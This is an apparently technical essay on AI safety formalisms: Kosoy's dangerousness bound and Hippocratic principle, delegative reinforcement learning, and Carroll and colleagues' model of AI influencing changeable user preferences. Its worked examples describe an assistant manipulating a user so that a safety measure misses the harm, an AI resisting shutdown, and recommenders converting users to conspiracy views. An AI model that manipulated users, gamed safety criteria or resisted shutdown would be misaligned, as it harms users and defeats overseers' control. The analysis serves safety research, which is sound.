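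Kosoy worries most about an AI that is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not powerful enough to know that it shouldn't. She therefore adds a second criterion besides the regret bound. The AI must not fail catastrophically in any world that satisfies a few basic assumptions, even if none of its hypotheses is accurate. Her examples are that a fallback called the baseline policy is fairly safe, that most questions the AI could ask are fairly safe, and that people's beliefs don't change too fast. She doesn't require the AI to find the best policy in all of these worlds, since no learning algorithm could.

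### Comparing the AI with a fallback

The baseline policy might be to do nothing or to imitate a human. Kosoy picks an event $S$ that the AI can observe and compares running the learning AI until $S$ with following the baseline until $S$. In both cases, the best policy by the user's own knowledge and preferences takes over once $S$ happens. The AI's dangerousness is the expected loss from running it:

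$$D_S = E[U \mid \pi_{\text{base}\to S}] - E[U \mid \pi_{\text{learn}\to S}]$$

If this is zero or negative, the AI does no worse than the baseline.

Suppose no current software can restore Ana's recordings, and let $S$ be the arrival of a better assistant that can. Restoring them would be worth 10 to her. The present assistant can delete them, which saves storage fees worth 2. The baseline is to leave them alone, which is worth 0.

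| Until $S$ | Reward before $S$ | Reward after $S$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Assistant deletes the recordings | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The dangerousness is 8. If the comparison left out $S$ and let both policies run for ever, nobody would restore the recordings. The baseline would earn 0 and the assistant 2, so the deletion would look like an improvement of 2. Kosoy includes $S$ because, without it, an AI could satisfy the criterion while permanently destroying opportunities that a better AI could have used.

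The AI can't avoid the measure by preventing $S$. If the assistant blocks the installation of its successor and does nothing else, Ana gets 0 instead of 10, so the dangerousness is 10. But dangerousness depends on the choice of $S$. If the successor has only a one-in-ten chance of arriving, leaving the recordings alone is worth 1 on average, and deleting them has a dangerousness of −1. Kosoy wants a bound that holds for every $S$, including events that are certain to happen, such as the arrival of next Friday.

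By the performance difference lemma, dangerousness for a consistent user is also a sum of Bellman errors, with $\pi_{\text{base}\to S}$ as the reference policy. Let $W(h)$ be the value of that policy from history $h$, and $Q^W(h,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ first. Once $S$ has happened, both policies choose the same actions, so the later errors are zero and

$$D_S = E\Big[\sum_{t<S} \big(W(h_t) - Q^W(h_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

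where the average is over what happens when the learning AI runs. Deleting the recordings has an error of 10 − 2 = 8. If the assistant deletes them on Monday and its successor arrives on Friday, the days in between add nothing, because there is nothing left to lose.

These errors can be negative, so gains can offset harm. Kosoy argues that an AI with sufficiently low dangerousness will almost certainly not cause catastrophic damage, but how low it must be depends on how useful the AI is. Suppose dangerousness is limited to 1 and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. To meet the limit, an AI that otherwise matches the baseline can have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the catastrophe. If it otherwise gains 5 over the baseline, the chance can be almost six in a thousand.

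The criterion also depends on the baseline being safe. Doing nothing is safe for an assistant that manages files but not for one that is driving a car. The baseline could instead be a learned imitation of a careful person, though a related safeguard can fail. Developers of language models commonly penalise a model in training for straying from a predictive "base policy". *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the base policy is a Bayesian model of a trusted person's behaviour, this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent, because the agent can stay close to a prediction of what the person would do without staying close to what she would in fact do.

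### How a change in the user can hide the harm

Kosoy extends dangerousness to changing users by keeping the sum and letting the user's preferences and beliefs at each moment judge the error made at that moment:

$$D_S = E\Big[\sum_{t<S} \big(W_t(h_t) - Q^W_t(h_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $W_t$ and $Q^W_t$ are the same values as before, according to the self at step $t$. Kosoy doesn't specify what replaces the best policy after $S$ when the user's selves disagree about which policy is best, but the equilibrium policy is the natural choice.

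Extending the example slightly shows a gap in this version. Suppose the assistant first has a conversation with Ana that lowers the value she puts on the restored recordings from 10 to 1, then deletes them and saves the 2 in fees.

The conversation does no damage by itself. If the assistant followed the baseline from then on, the recordings would survive until $S$. Ana's later self would still choose to have them restored, since she values that at 1, which is better than nothing. Her original self values it at 10, so the error of the conversation is 10 − 10 = 0. By the time of the deletion, the altered self's values are used to measure the error. She values keeping the recordings at 1 and deleting them at 2, so the error is 1 − 2 = −1. The total is also −1, which counts as a slight improvement over the baseline, although the original self has lost 8.

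Regret against the equilibrium policy gives a different result because it accounts for what the altered self will want the assistant to do. The equilibrium policy deletes the recordings after the conversation. If Ana's original self foresees this, she values having the conversation at 2 and avoiding it at 10.

| Action | Error in the dangerousness sum | Error in the regret sum |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
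| Deletion | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Total | −1 | 8 |

By the regret sum, the conversation is the mistake. But we can rely on an AI to keep its regret low only if it has an accurate model of Ana, including how the conversation would affect her. Dangerousness was meant for cases where it has no such model. Regret also leaves out the harm if Ana herself doesn't foresee the conversation's effect.

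The dangerousness sum goes wrong because, when different selves judge successive errors, it also includes changes in how much they value what is at stake. The original self's loss is 8, and the drop in the recordings' value from 10 to 1 takes 9 off the total. A stronger manipulation would be easier to detect. Suppose the conversation made Ana dislike the recordings so much that she wouldn't have them restored even for free. If her original self foresaw this, she would expect to lose all 10 and would count the conversation itself as an error of 10.

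### Slow change and safe questions

Kosoy's assumption that beliefs don't change too fast doesn't close this gap. It covers only beliefs, and the conversation may have changed Ana's preferences. Suppose it covered both, so that the value of the recordings could fall by at most 0.5 a day. After four days of persuasion at that rate, they are still worth 8 to her, and deleting them has an error of 6. After sixteen days they are worth 2, and deleting them has no error.

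The harm that revaluations can hide is at most the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before $S$. The assumption is therefore useful if $S$ comes soon, but a patient AI can get around it, and a bound for every $S$ has to include distant events. Limiting the total change would help more, as would comparing Ana's preferences with those she would have had under the baseline. A limit based on how people ordinarily change also may not hold for someone who talks to a persuasive AI every day.

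Kosoy's Dialogic Reinforcement Learning deals with manipulation more directly by combining the assumption that most questions are fairly safe with quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the best. Suppose that one in 10,000 possible questions would manipulate Ana. An AI that searches for the most effective question might choose a manipulative one. If it instead picks at random from the best 1 per cent, the chance of a manipulative question is at most one in a hundred, even if every manipulative question is in that group.

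This protection weakens as the AI asks more questions. If each question independently has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being manipulative, the chance of at least one manipulative question among a hundred is about 63 per cent. The AI would need to ask safer questions, or fewer of them. Kosoy expects it to learn over time which kinds of question to avoid.

### An AI that its user wants to shut down

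Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it doesn't resist its users' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Kosoy relates dangerousness to corrigibility with an example in which a user tries to shut down an AI that has three possible responses. The baseline is to comply, and the user's stated beliefs support the shutdown. The figures here are only for illustration:

| Response | Loss by the user's beliefs |
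|---|---|
| Comply | 0 |
| Resist defensively, by blocking the shutdown without irreversible damage | 0.1 for each hour of delay |
| Resist offensively, by doing something irreversible to the user so that she stops trying | 50, permanently |

With a dangerousness limit of 1, the AI could resist defensively for at most ten hours and could not resist offensively at all. Kosoy likewise concludes, without numbers, that the AI should at most resist defensively for a short time and then comply. She considers this much more corrigible than cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a design in which the AI tries to maximise a reward function that only the human knows. CIRL has no guarantees when realizability fails, and she knows of no general guarantee even when realizability holds.

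The example is less reassuring if the AI has already been useful. Because the sum includes earlier gains, an assistant that is already 3 above the baseline could resist for forty hours and stay within the limit. The manipulation gap also applies, because if the AI first persuades Ana that the shutdown is unimportant, the self who judges its later resistance will no longer mind.

Kosoy suggested an additional safeguard for an AI whose assumptions are wrong. The designer gives a small initial probability to the hypothesis that all the AI's other assumptions are mistaken and that shutting down is far better than anything else. Patterns that contradict the AI's assumptions raise this probability, and the AI shuts down when it considers it likely enough that the user would confirm the hypothesis if asked. Kosoy concedes that this doesn't help if the user would confirm it only after a catastrophe.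 The safeguard would not have saved Ana's recordings either, because the AI's mistaken hypothesis about her had predicted her twenty choices well.

A commenter thought that dangerousness was close or even identical to attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The commenter had argued that this method could avoid catastrophes and lead to something like corrigibility. Kosoy replied that a dangerousness bound is a requirement that any algorithm may or may not meet, whereas attainable utility preservation is a particular way of modifying a learning algorithm. She added that she had proposed the bound mainly to formalise the condition that running the AI won't make things worse than not running it, rather than to achieve corrigibility.

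In the example of the recordings, dangerousness counts their deletion as a loss of 8 because Ana would have valued them at 10. Attainable utility preservation can be applied without knowing how much she values them, but it penalises the deletion only if one of the goals it tracks depends on them.

### Acting only on predictions that have been checked

An AI that always follows the baseline meets the bound, with zero dangerousness, but there is little point in running it. Kosoy argues that an AI could meet the bound and still do more than the baseline, even without an accurate model of the user. She treats the user's beliefs as a list of answers to possible questions. The AI draws questions at random from a fixed distribution, predicts the answers and checks its predictions. If they are usually right, it has learned something reliable about the user, whatever its initial hypotheses were. It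 then departs from the baseline only to take actions that are safe according to this tested knowledge.

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts Ana's answers to 300 random questions. If it were wrong about 1 per cent or more of all such questions, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting all 300 right. This reasoning doesn't assume realizability, but it does assume that Ana's answers stay the same during the test, so slow change matters here too.

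The result applies to random questions, but an AI doesn't choose its actions at random. If the assistant wrongly predicts Ana's opinion of 1 per cent of actions, it will be wrong about roughly 100 out of 10,000. When it looks for the most beneficial action among those it thinks she would approve, it may well choose one of those 100, because an action she would forbid can look very attractive to an AI that doesn't know her reasons. Asking her about the action before taking it would reduce this risk.

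People's answers may also change over a much shorter period, as they did when Gallup reordered its questions about Clinton and Gore. Kosoy recognises that order can matter even when the questions are not manipulative, and argues that if a user's beliefs allow several equally plausible interpretations, learning any one of them should be good enough. That seems reasonable for choosing how to help the user, but less so for deciding what is safe. If Ana would approve of deleting the recordings when asked first about storage costs but refuse when asked first about her grandmother, a cautious assistant should keep them.

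Kosoy's own doubt is more serious. Her design may need debate, in which the AI also presents arguments against its own explanations so that the user isn't misled, and she thinks a dangerousness bound is probably infeasible in that case. The AI can become certain how a user will answer a question, but in the worst case it can't become certain that no rebuttal would change her answer. Testing 300 random rebuttals could show that few rebuttals would change Ana's mind, but not that none would. A designer could settle for the answer the user gives after a fixed number of arguments, which the AI can test, but the safety of an action would then depend on who chose the arguments.

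A bound, if feasible, could make AI systems that nobody fully understands safer to use. Kosoy imagines a system that produces a formal certificate of safety for each action it proposes, and a simple program that checks the certificate. Users would have to trust the checker but not the system. The system could still do harm just by running, for example by finding a way to affect the world other than through its approved actions, so this would require a separate safeguard.

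### What researchers have proved about asking for help

The closest theorem is Kosoy's result for delegative reinforcement learning, which is about avoiding traps, states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. In each round, the agent either acts or lets an adviser act and observes what she does. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state she takes an action that is best in the long run with probability above some minimum $\epsilon$. She can otherwise do the task badly, so an agent that always delegated would be safe but might get little reward.

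The agent begins with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. At the start of each time interval, it samples one hypothesis from its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates to the adviser. After every round, it updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

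The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns from each one. Its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is $\ln N$, and each delegation is expected to remove an amount at least proportional to $\eta\epsilon$. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most proportional to $\ln N / (\eta\epsilon)$. Discarding the true hypothesis could lead the agent into a trap. A lower threshold makes this mistake less likely but makes the agent ask for help more often.

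With suitable settings, the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. A planning horizon 10,000 times as long cuts the bound on loss per round to a tenth and requires ten times as many delegations. But with 100 hypotheses, ten actions, $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and every other factor in the bound set to 1, the guarantee rules nothing out until the horizon reaches about 10¹⁴ rounds, which is about three million years at one round a second. Worst-case bounds are often very loose, so the algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

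Kosoy's theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment and adviser are among the $N$ hypotheses. It requires finitely many states and actions, and a planning horizon that the designer fixes in advance. The most important assumptions for a user like Ana are that the reward function never changes and that the adviser is safe in every state. If a conversation could persuade Ana to delete her recordings, she would not be a safe adviser by her original preferences. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can avoid traps while it is ignorant of the world, but it does not show that the agent can do so while it misunderstands its user.

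Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that, with a mentor's help, avoiding catastrophe is no harder than ordinary online learning. It assumes local generalization, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. It left open whether an agent with only one attempt and some irreversible actions can also earn high reward while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives such a guarantee without requiring the mentor to be optimal.

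The 2025 result compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have received acting on her own. If she would have reached a good state and the agent is stuck in a bad one, the shortfall counts against the agent at every remaining step. The mentor thus has much the same role as Kosoy's baseline, but the comparison has no counterpart to $S$. Deleting the recordings would not count against the agent if the mentor would never have had them restored. The mentor also follows a fixed rule, so the result covers changes of mind only if the agent can treat them as part of its current situation.

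### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy later proposed a similar criterion, the Hippocratic principle. An AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if she handled them herself. If someone has a Hippocratic AI and is deciding whether to run it or keep working on other designs, the principle implies that running it is at least as good, judged by her own beliefs.

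In the formal version, the AI and the user share the same controls, and the AI decides at each moment which of them acts. For every event $T$ that is certain to happen eventually,

$$E_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(E_{\text{user}}[V_\upsilon(T)] - E_{\text{AI}}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big] \le \epsilon$$

where $\upsilon$ is a possible universe, $\zeta$ the AI's prior over universes, and $V_\upsilon(T)$ the value of the situation after $T$ from the user's point of view. The small plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, and here $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, and the AI would gain 10 for Ana in one and lose 8 in the other. On average she gains 1, but the left-hand side is ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4, so the AI breaks the rule unless the tolerance is at least 4. A possible gain in one universe can't pay for harm in another. And because only the situation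 after $T$ counts, an AI can't use rewards that the user has already enjoyed to excuse later damage.

Kosoy also outlined a way to satisfy the principle. The user regularly reports how likely she is to have succeeded or failed at a task by various dates if she carries on alone. The AI learns to predict what she would do over a short period, samples possible courses of action from its predictions, and picks at random from those after which she would report the best prospects. It then repeats this for the next period. Since every step is something she might have done herself, the AI is unlikely to manipulate her unless she was likely to be manipulated anyway.

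If one in a thousand of the user's possible courses of action would corrupt her reports and the AI picks from the best tenth, the risk per period is at most one in a hundred. Over fifty periods the risk could reach about 40 per cent, so the AI has to choose less aggressively if the task is long. Kosoy intends the AI to adjust the selection so that each step improves the user's prospects on average. She later noted that this version was not completely right and pointed to a revised one.

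Her outline treats manipulating the user as a failure of the task, which would rule out the conversation about the recordings. But the AI would need to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, and the formula doesn't specify which of the user's changing points of view determines $V_\upsilon$.

A commenter doubted that an AI could greatly outperform people if it can only pass through situations that people recognise as good. Kosoy accepted that such an AI would play chess much better than its user but worse than an AI that simply tried to win, and thought this might be good enough. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she is fairly pessimistic about building alignment on corrigibility, which she finds hard to formalise. However, she names the Hippocratic principle as a weak form of corrigibility that might be feasible. She also describes a research direction, Expanding Safety Envelope, in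 which an AI starts with actions known to be safe and uses what it learns from them to find other safe actions. She expects these discoveries to be approximate at best when the set of hypotheses is rich.

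## Comparing objectives when the AI can change what the user wants

Once Ana's assistant had talked her out of caring about her recordings, it could delete them with little apparent harm. An AI can learn this kind of behaviour without anyone intending it, because most training methods assume that the user's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a decision model without this assumption and uses it to compare eight ways of defining what an AI should do for a person it can change.

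### A model in which the reward function can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and one reward function. A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set of reward parameters. Each parameter $\theta$ picks out a reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition rule

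$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next state $s_{t+1}$ and the next parameter $\theta_{t+1}$ together. An action can therefore change the world, the user or both.

Carroll and colleagues call $\theta$ the user's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects her ratings, including beliefs and moods. Kosoy, in contrast, models beliefs separately. Carroll and colleagues define $\theta$ this broadly because current methods of learning rewards can't separate these factors. If a user clicks on a misleading headline, such a method may infer that she prefers misleading headlines.

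The main example is Bob, who is either a sceptic or a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing makes him a sceptic.

| | Rating of conspiracy content | Rating of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Each version of Bob judges every step by his current ratings, including steps after he has changed. Sceptical Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them. The best policy by his ratings is never to show them, while the best by conspiracist Bob's ratings is always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the user could come to have.

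A designer can treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the ordinary state and use a single reward function that depends on it, but this does not remove the ambiguity. For any way of scoring a whole sequence of events in a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same best policies. Its state records the full history, and it gives the whole score as reward at the end. The designer must still choose how to score the sequence before making the conversion. The obvious choice is to have Bob rate each step according to his cognitive state at that step, but this is one of the eight notions and has serious problems of its own.

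### How ordinary training rewards influence

Suppose a company trains a recommender system to maximise clicks and assumes that each user's tastes are fixed. The system shows a user something and records whether she clicks, which depends on her tastes at that moment. Training adds up her clicks over many steps and adjusts the policy towards the sequences of recommendations with the highest totals. Some of those sequences change her tastes in ways that make later clicks more likely. Training reinforces them too, because the total counts clicks the same way whether they come from better recommendations for her existing tastes or from changes to those tastes.

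Over three steps with Bob, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so training favours the policy that converts him. Over two steps, converting him earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over $H$ steps, converting him earns $100(H-2)$ and doing nothing earns $10H$, so converting him is better whenever $H$ is above 2.

Bob's objection to being converted therefore counts only once, while his later approval counts at every step. Even if he rated his first exposure at −1,000, the AI would convert him given 13 steps. One could argue that if Bob really objected, he would rate it lower the longer the horizon was. Carroll and colleagues reply that conspiracist Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two would keep escalating their ratings for ever.

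They also prove a general result for a user with two possible reward functions, in a finite world without chance, where she can't change back. If her long-run average reward per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, and the horizon is long enough, then every policy that maximises her total reward will change her. Here each step is rated by the reward function she has at the time. The result holds because the gain from the change grows with every step, while the reward lost in bringing it about stays the same. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he reverts whenever the AI does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar.

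An AI may even gain by doing things that the user would rather it didn't, both before and after it changes her. In another of their examples, a user rates inaction at 5 and an intrusive action at 0. The intrusion changes her so that she rates everything 20 points higher, with inaction at 25 and the intrusion at 20. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15 in total, but two intrusions followed by inaction score 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Adding up the ratings assumes that a point means the same to both selves, and so does adding up their Bellman errors.

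This description fits recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning quite well, because their rewards come from what users click at the time. It fits chatbots less closely, because developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a chatbot's answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. These people are often paid annotators rather than users, in which case any incentive is to influence the annotators. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that matching such methods to their model requires many simplifications.

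### The eight notions

Each notion specifies which of the user's reward functions to use when rating each step. The table applies the notions to Bob, who starts as a sceptic, over three steps. The recommendations come from Carroll and colleagues, and the totals follow from their ratings.

| Notion | Whose ratings count | Total for never showing | Total for always showing | Recommendation | Where it fails |
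|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 | Always show | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Bob's after the last step | 30 | 300 | Always show | Converts Bob, even with one step |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Never show | Keeps Bob a conspiracist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have at each step if the AI did nothing | 30 | −300 | Never show | Makes Derek an unhappy poet |
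| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the AI must not affect how they develop | 30 | Not allowed | Never show | Rules out helpful changes |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the present step only | 10 | −100 | Never show | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one Bob chosen by the designer | 30 (sceptic) or −300 (conspiracist) | −300 (sceptic) or 300 (conspiracist) | Depends on the choice | The designer may choose badly |
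| ParetoUD | Those of every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Allowed | Not allowed | Never show | Often allows only inaction |

Real-time reward is attractive because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Final reward relies on hindsight, which often improves with age. But final reward ignores what the person wanted at every earlier point, so it gives the AI even more freedom to change what they want. When there is only one step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory earns a reward of 100, because he rates it after it has converted him.

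RLHF resembles final reward if each word of an answer counts as a step, since the annotator judges the answer after reading all of it. If each whole answer counts as one step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the first interpretation may help explain why chatbots flatter people, although they admit that it stretches the idea of preference change.

Under initial reward, changing the user won't alter the ratings, so the AI seems to have no reason to try. This works if Bob starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a conspiracist, the AI keeps him that way and would convert him back if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because by then he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

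An AI can also serve a person's initial preferences by changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He won't pursue this ambition unless his AI assistant motivates him, and once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each step at −10. Under initial reward, the AI makes him a poet and keeps him one. Under final reward, it encourages him at every step except the last. His ambition then returns in time for the final rating, so he approves of the career he disliked.

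Natural shifts reward allows for people to develop by judging each step with the ratings the person would have had by then without the AI, so the AI can't gain by changing those ratings. But Derek would still dream of being a poet without the AI, so the AI makes him one. Clickbait raises a similar problem. A user at first enjoys it more than ordinary news, but it leaves her disillusioned with all her recommendations. She would never have become disillusioned if the AI had shown her only news, so natural shifts reward uses the ratings of a user who has never been let down by clickbait, and the AI keeps serving it.

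Under constrained real-time reward, the AI must not change how likely the user's cognitive state is to develop in any particular way. The best policy is then to show the ordinary news in the clickbait example and to do nothing in the other four examples in the comparison. If the cognitive state includes beliefs, the rule is so strict that Ana's assistant would break it by telling her that rain was likely on Saturday. A designer could exclude beliefs from the cognitive state, but would then need a separate rule to stop the AI from deceiving the user.

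Privileged reward depends entirely on which self's ratings the designer chooses. That might be an actual self, or an ideal one who is calm and fully informed. Even a reasonable choice doesn't prevent unwanted influence. If the designer chose ambitious Derek's ratings, Derek would still end up an unhappy poet.

### Requiring every possible self to agree

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal for allowing influence when it is clearly good. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable (UD) if

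$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \ge E_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

for every $\theta$ the user could reach. The AI must then choose a Pareto-efficient policy among these, meaning one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. No step requires comparing the size of one self's gain with another's.

This objective works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor will prefer whichever career he or she ends up in, but the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors think that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. Under constrained real-time reward, it would have to leave Taylor stuck.

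ParetoUD can be much too cautious because it gives a veto to every self the AI could create. Suppose Ana wants Italian lessons and would still be glad of them after taking some, but the AI could discourage her for months until she would rather have no lessons. That possible Ana would veto the lessons even if the AI was never going to discourage her. The problem gets worse as an AI gains more ways to change people, because more possible selves can then veto its help.

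Unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He currently aims for two, drinks one, and rates his situation at −1. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two, but he then rates his situation at −5, because he is both anxious and disappointed. Under ParetoUD, the AI should still make him anxious, because every possible Charlie, judging by his own target, would rather drink two units than one.

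None of the ratings given by the different versions of Charlie includes the downside of becoming a more anxious version. The reward functions in a DR-MDP assign values to states and actions, so they can't directly represent a wish not to become a different kind of person. Carroll and colleagues recognise this limitation and classify Charlie's result as hard to assess.

### When a shorter horizon helps

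The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which an AI adds up rewards. The AI converts Bob only if its horizon is three steps or more, so a designer might hope to prevent influence by keeping the horizon short.

To test this idea, Carroll and colleagues define influence as any change in how the user's reward function develops compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the user. The definition includes accidental effects as well as welcome ones such as good teaching, so an incentive for influence isn't necessarily a fault.

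A short horizon reduces influence in two ways. An AI trained on five-step episodes can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps, whether it's teaching a difficult idea or wearing down someone's resistance. The AI may also lack the time to make up for the initial loss from influencing the user, as in Bob's case when the horizon is two steps.

But a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of influence. An AI that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that counts enough later clicks will also account for those it loses when clickbait erodes the user's trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could make slower forms of influence worthwhile for the AI, such as building addictive habits.

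The same influence can become worthwhile as the horizon grows, then stop being worthwhile as it grows further. In one constructed example, inaction earns 1 at every step. Influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the amount per step eventually falling below zero.

| Horizon | Total for inaction | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
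| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The AI influences the user only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. A designer would have to know this range in advance to choose a safe horizon, and a real system has many ways to influence its user.

The effect also depends on whether the AI plans for a fixed final step. Under real-time reward with a fixed final step, the AI shows ordinary news until the end and then serves clickbait, because losing the user's trust can no longer reduce its reward. If it instead replans at every step, looking at least two steps ahead, it never reaches the final step of a plan and never serves clickbait.

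A system can also have a longer horizon than its design suggests. In 2016, YouTube was choosing each video by the expected watch time for the whole session. It chose one video at a time, but the expected watch time depended on everything the system would recommend afterwards. A company that repeatedly deploys such a system, measures the sessions and retrains it is in effect carrying out policy iteration over the entire session. With accurate predictions and an unchanging environment, the system would converge on the best policy for a long horizon. Real platforms don't fully meet those conditions, but a designer should still judge the horizon by the period the metric covers rather than the number of choices made at once.

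### What the examples establish

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either lead to undesirable influence or are too risk-averse, and suggest that no straightforward solution may exist. They base this conclusion on examples, and their theorem about long horizons applies only to real-time reward. A single example is enough to show that an objective can fail, if one agrees that the outcome is bad. But the examples don't show how often such cases occur in practice, or that every other objective would fail too.

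The evidence that some notions permit undesirable influence is stronger than the evidence that others are too cautious. The paper labels the results of each notion in five examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and invites readers to disagree. Six notions have at least one undesirable result. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD have none, because doing nothing, or showing ordinary news, is acceptable or nearly so in all five examples. It is very plausible that these two would often prevent an AI from being useful, as critics object and Ana's Italian lessons illustrate, but the five examples mostly test whether an AI does harm.

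They also omitted some candidates, including minimax regret, which chooses the policy that minimises the largest loss to any self. They expected it to have similar problems, and Bob's ratings support this. Sceptical Bob loses 110 whenever the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, and conspiracist Bob loses 200 whenever it doesn't. To equalise their losses, the AI would show conspiracy theories about 65 per cent of the time, which is hard to defend.

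The paper's closest approach to a general impossibility argument is an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energised Diana rates them at 100 and −100. The ratings and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. A rule that uses only ratings and transitions has to treat both cases alike, so it must get one of them wrong.

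This argument holds for anyone who accepts both judgements. It shows that such a rule needs information that distinguishes Diana from Bob, for example why her ratings change or which ratings she would endorse on reflection. It doesn't rule out a richer model, or an objective designed for exercise apps alone.

The comparison also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the user. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the user's selves would disagree even if the designer knew all this. They are right about the disagreement, but the assumption hides a practical difference between the objectives. Real-time and myopic reward need only the ratings a user gives at the time, while initial reward requires knowing what sceptical Bob thinks of content that the AI will show to conspiracist Bob. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically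 Inconsistent Models* (2023) describes a similar difficulty in economics, where choice data don't reveal plans that a person later abandoned. So the objectives that are easiest to train on are also among the most prone to undesirable influence.

Three of the notions compare the AI with inaction, which is often hard to define. Social media researchers have used chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all as baselines, and whether a recommender had influenced someone would depend on which baseline was used. The notions also assume that an AI should satisfy preferences of some kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, disputes this.

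*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the DR-MDP and argues that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial unless a designer adds some way of judging preference change. This is true for Bob but not in general, since ParetoUD lets an AI help Taylor. The paper proposes including how a person's evaluations develop in the definition of the AI's objective. This addresses the gap that Diana's case exposes, although someone still has to decide which developments are good.

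### Equilibrium regret for Bob and Diana

Kosoy's equilibrium among selves, which corresponds to Skalse and Abate's sophisticated planner, is not one of the eight notions, but two related approaches are. Skalse and Abate's committed planner maximises initial reward. If an AI using initial reward replans at every step according to the user's current preferences, it becomes their naive planner.

Neither Kosoy nor Carroll and colleagues apply equilibrium regret to Bob, but backward induction gives the result. At the last step, sceptical Bob wants the AI to do nothing, and conspiracist Bob wants it to show him conspiracy theories. One step earlier, sceptical Bob gets 10 + 10 = 20 if the AI does nothing. If it converts him, he gets −100 − 100 = −200, because once converted he will have it show him more conspiracy theories. At the first of three steps, the same comparison is 30 against −300. The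 equilibrium policy therefore leaves sceptical Bob alone and shows conspiracy theories to conspiracist Bob.

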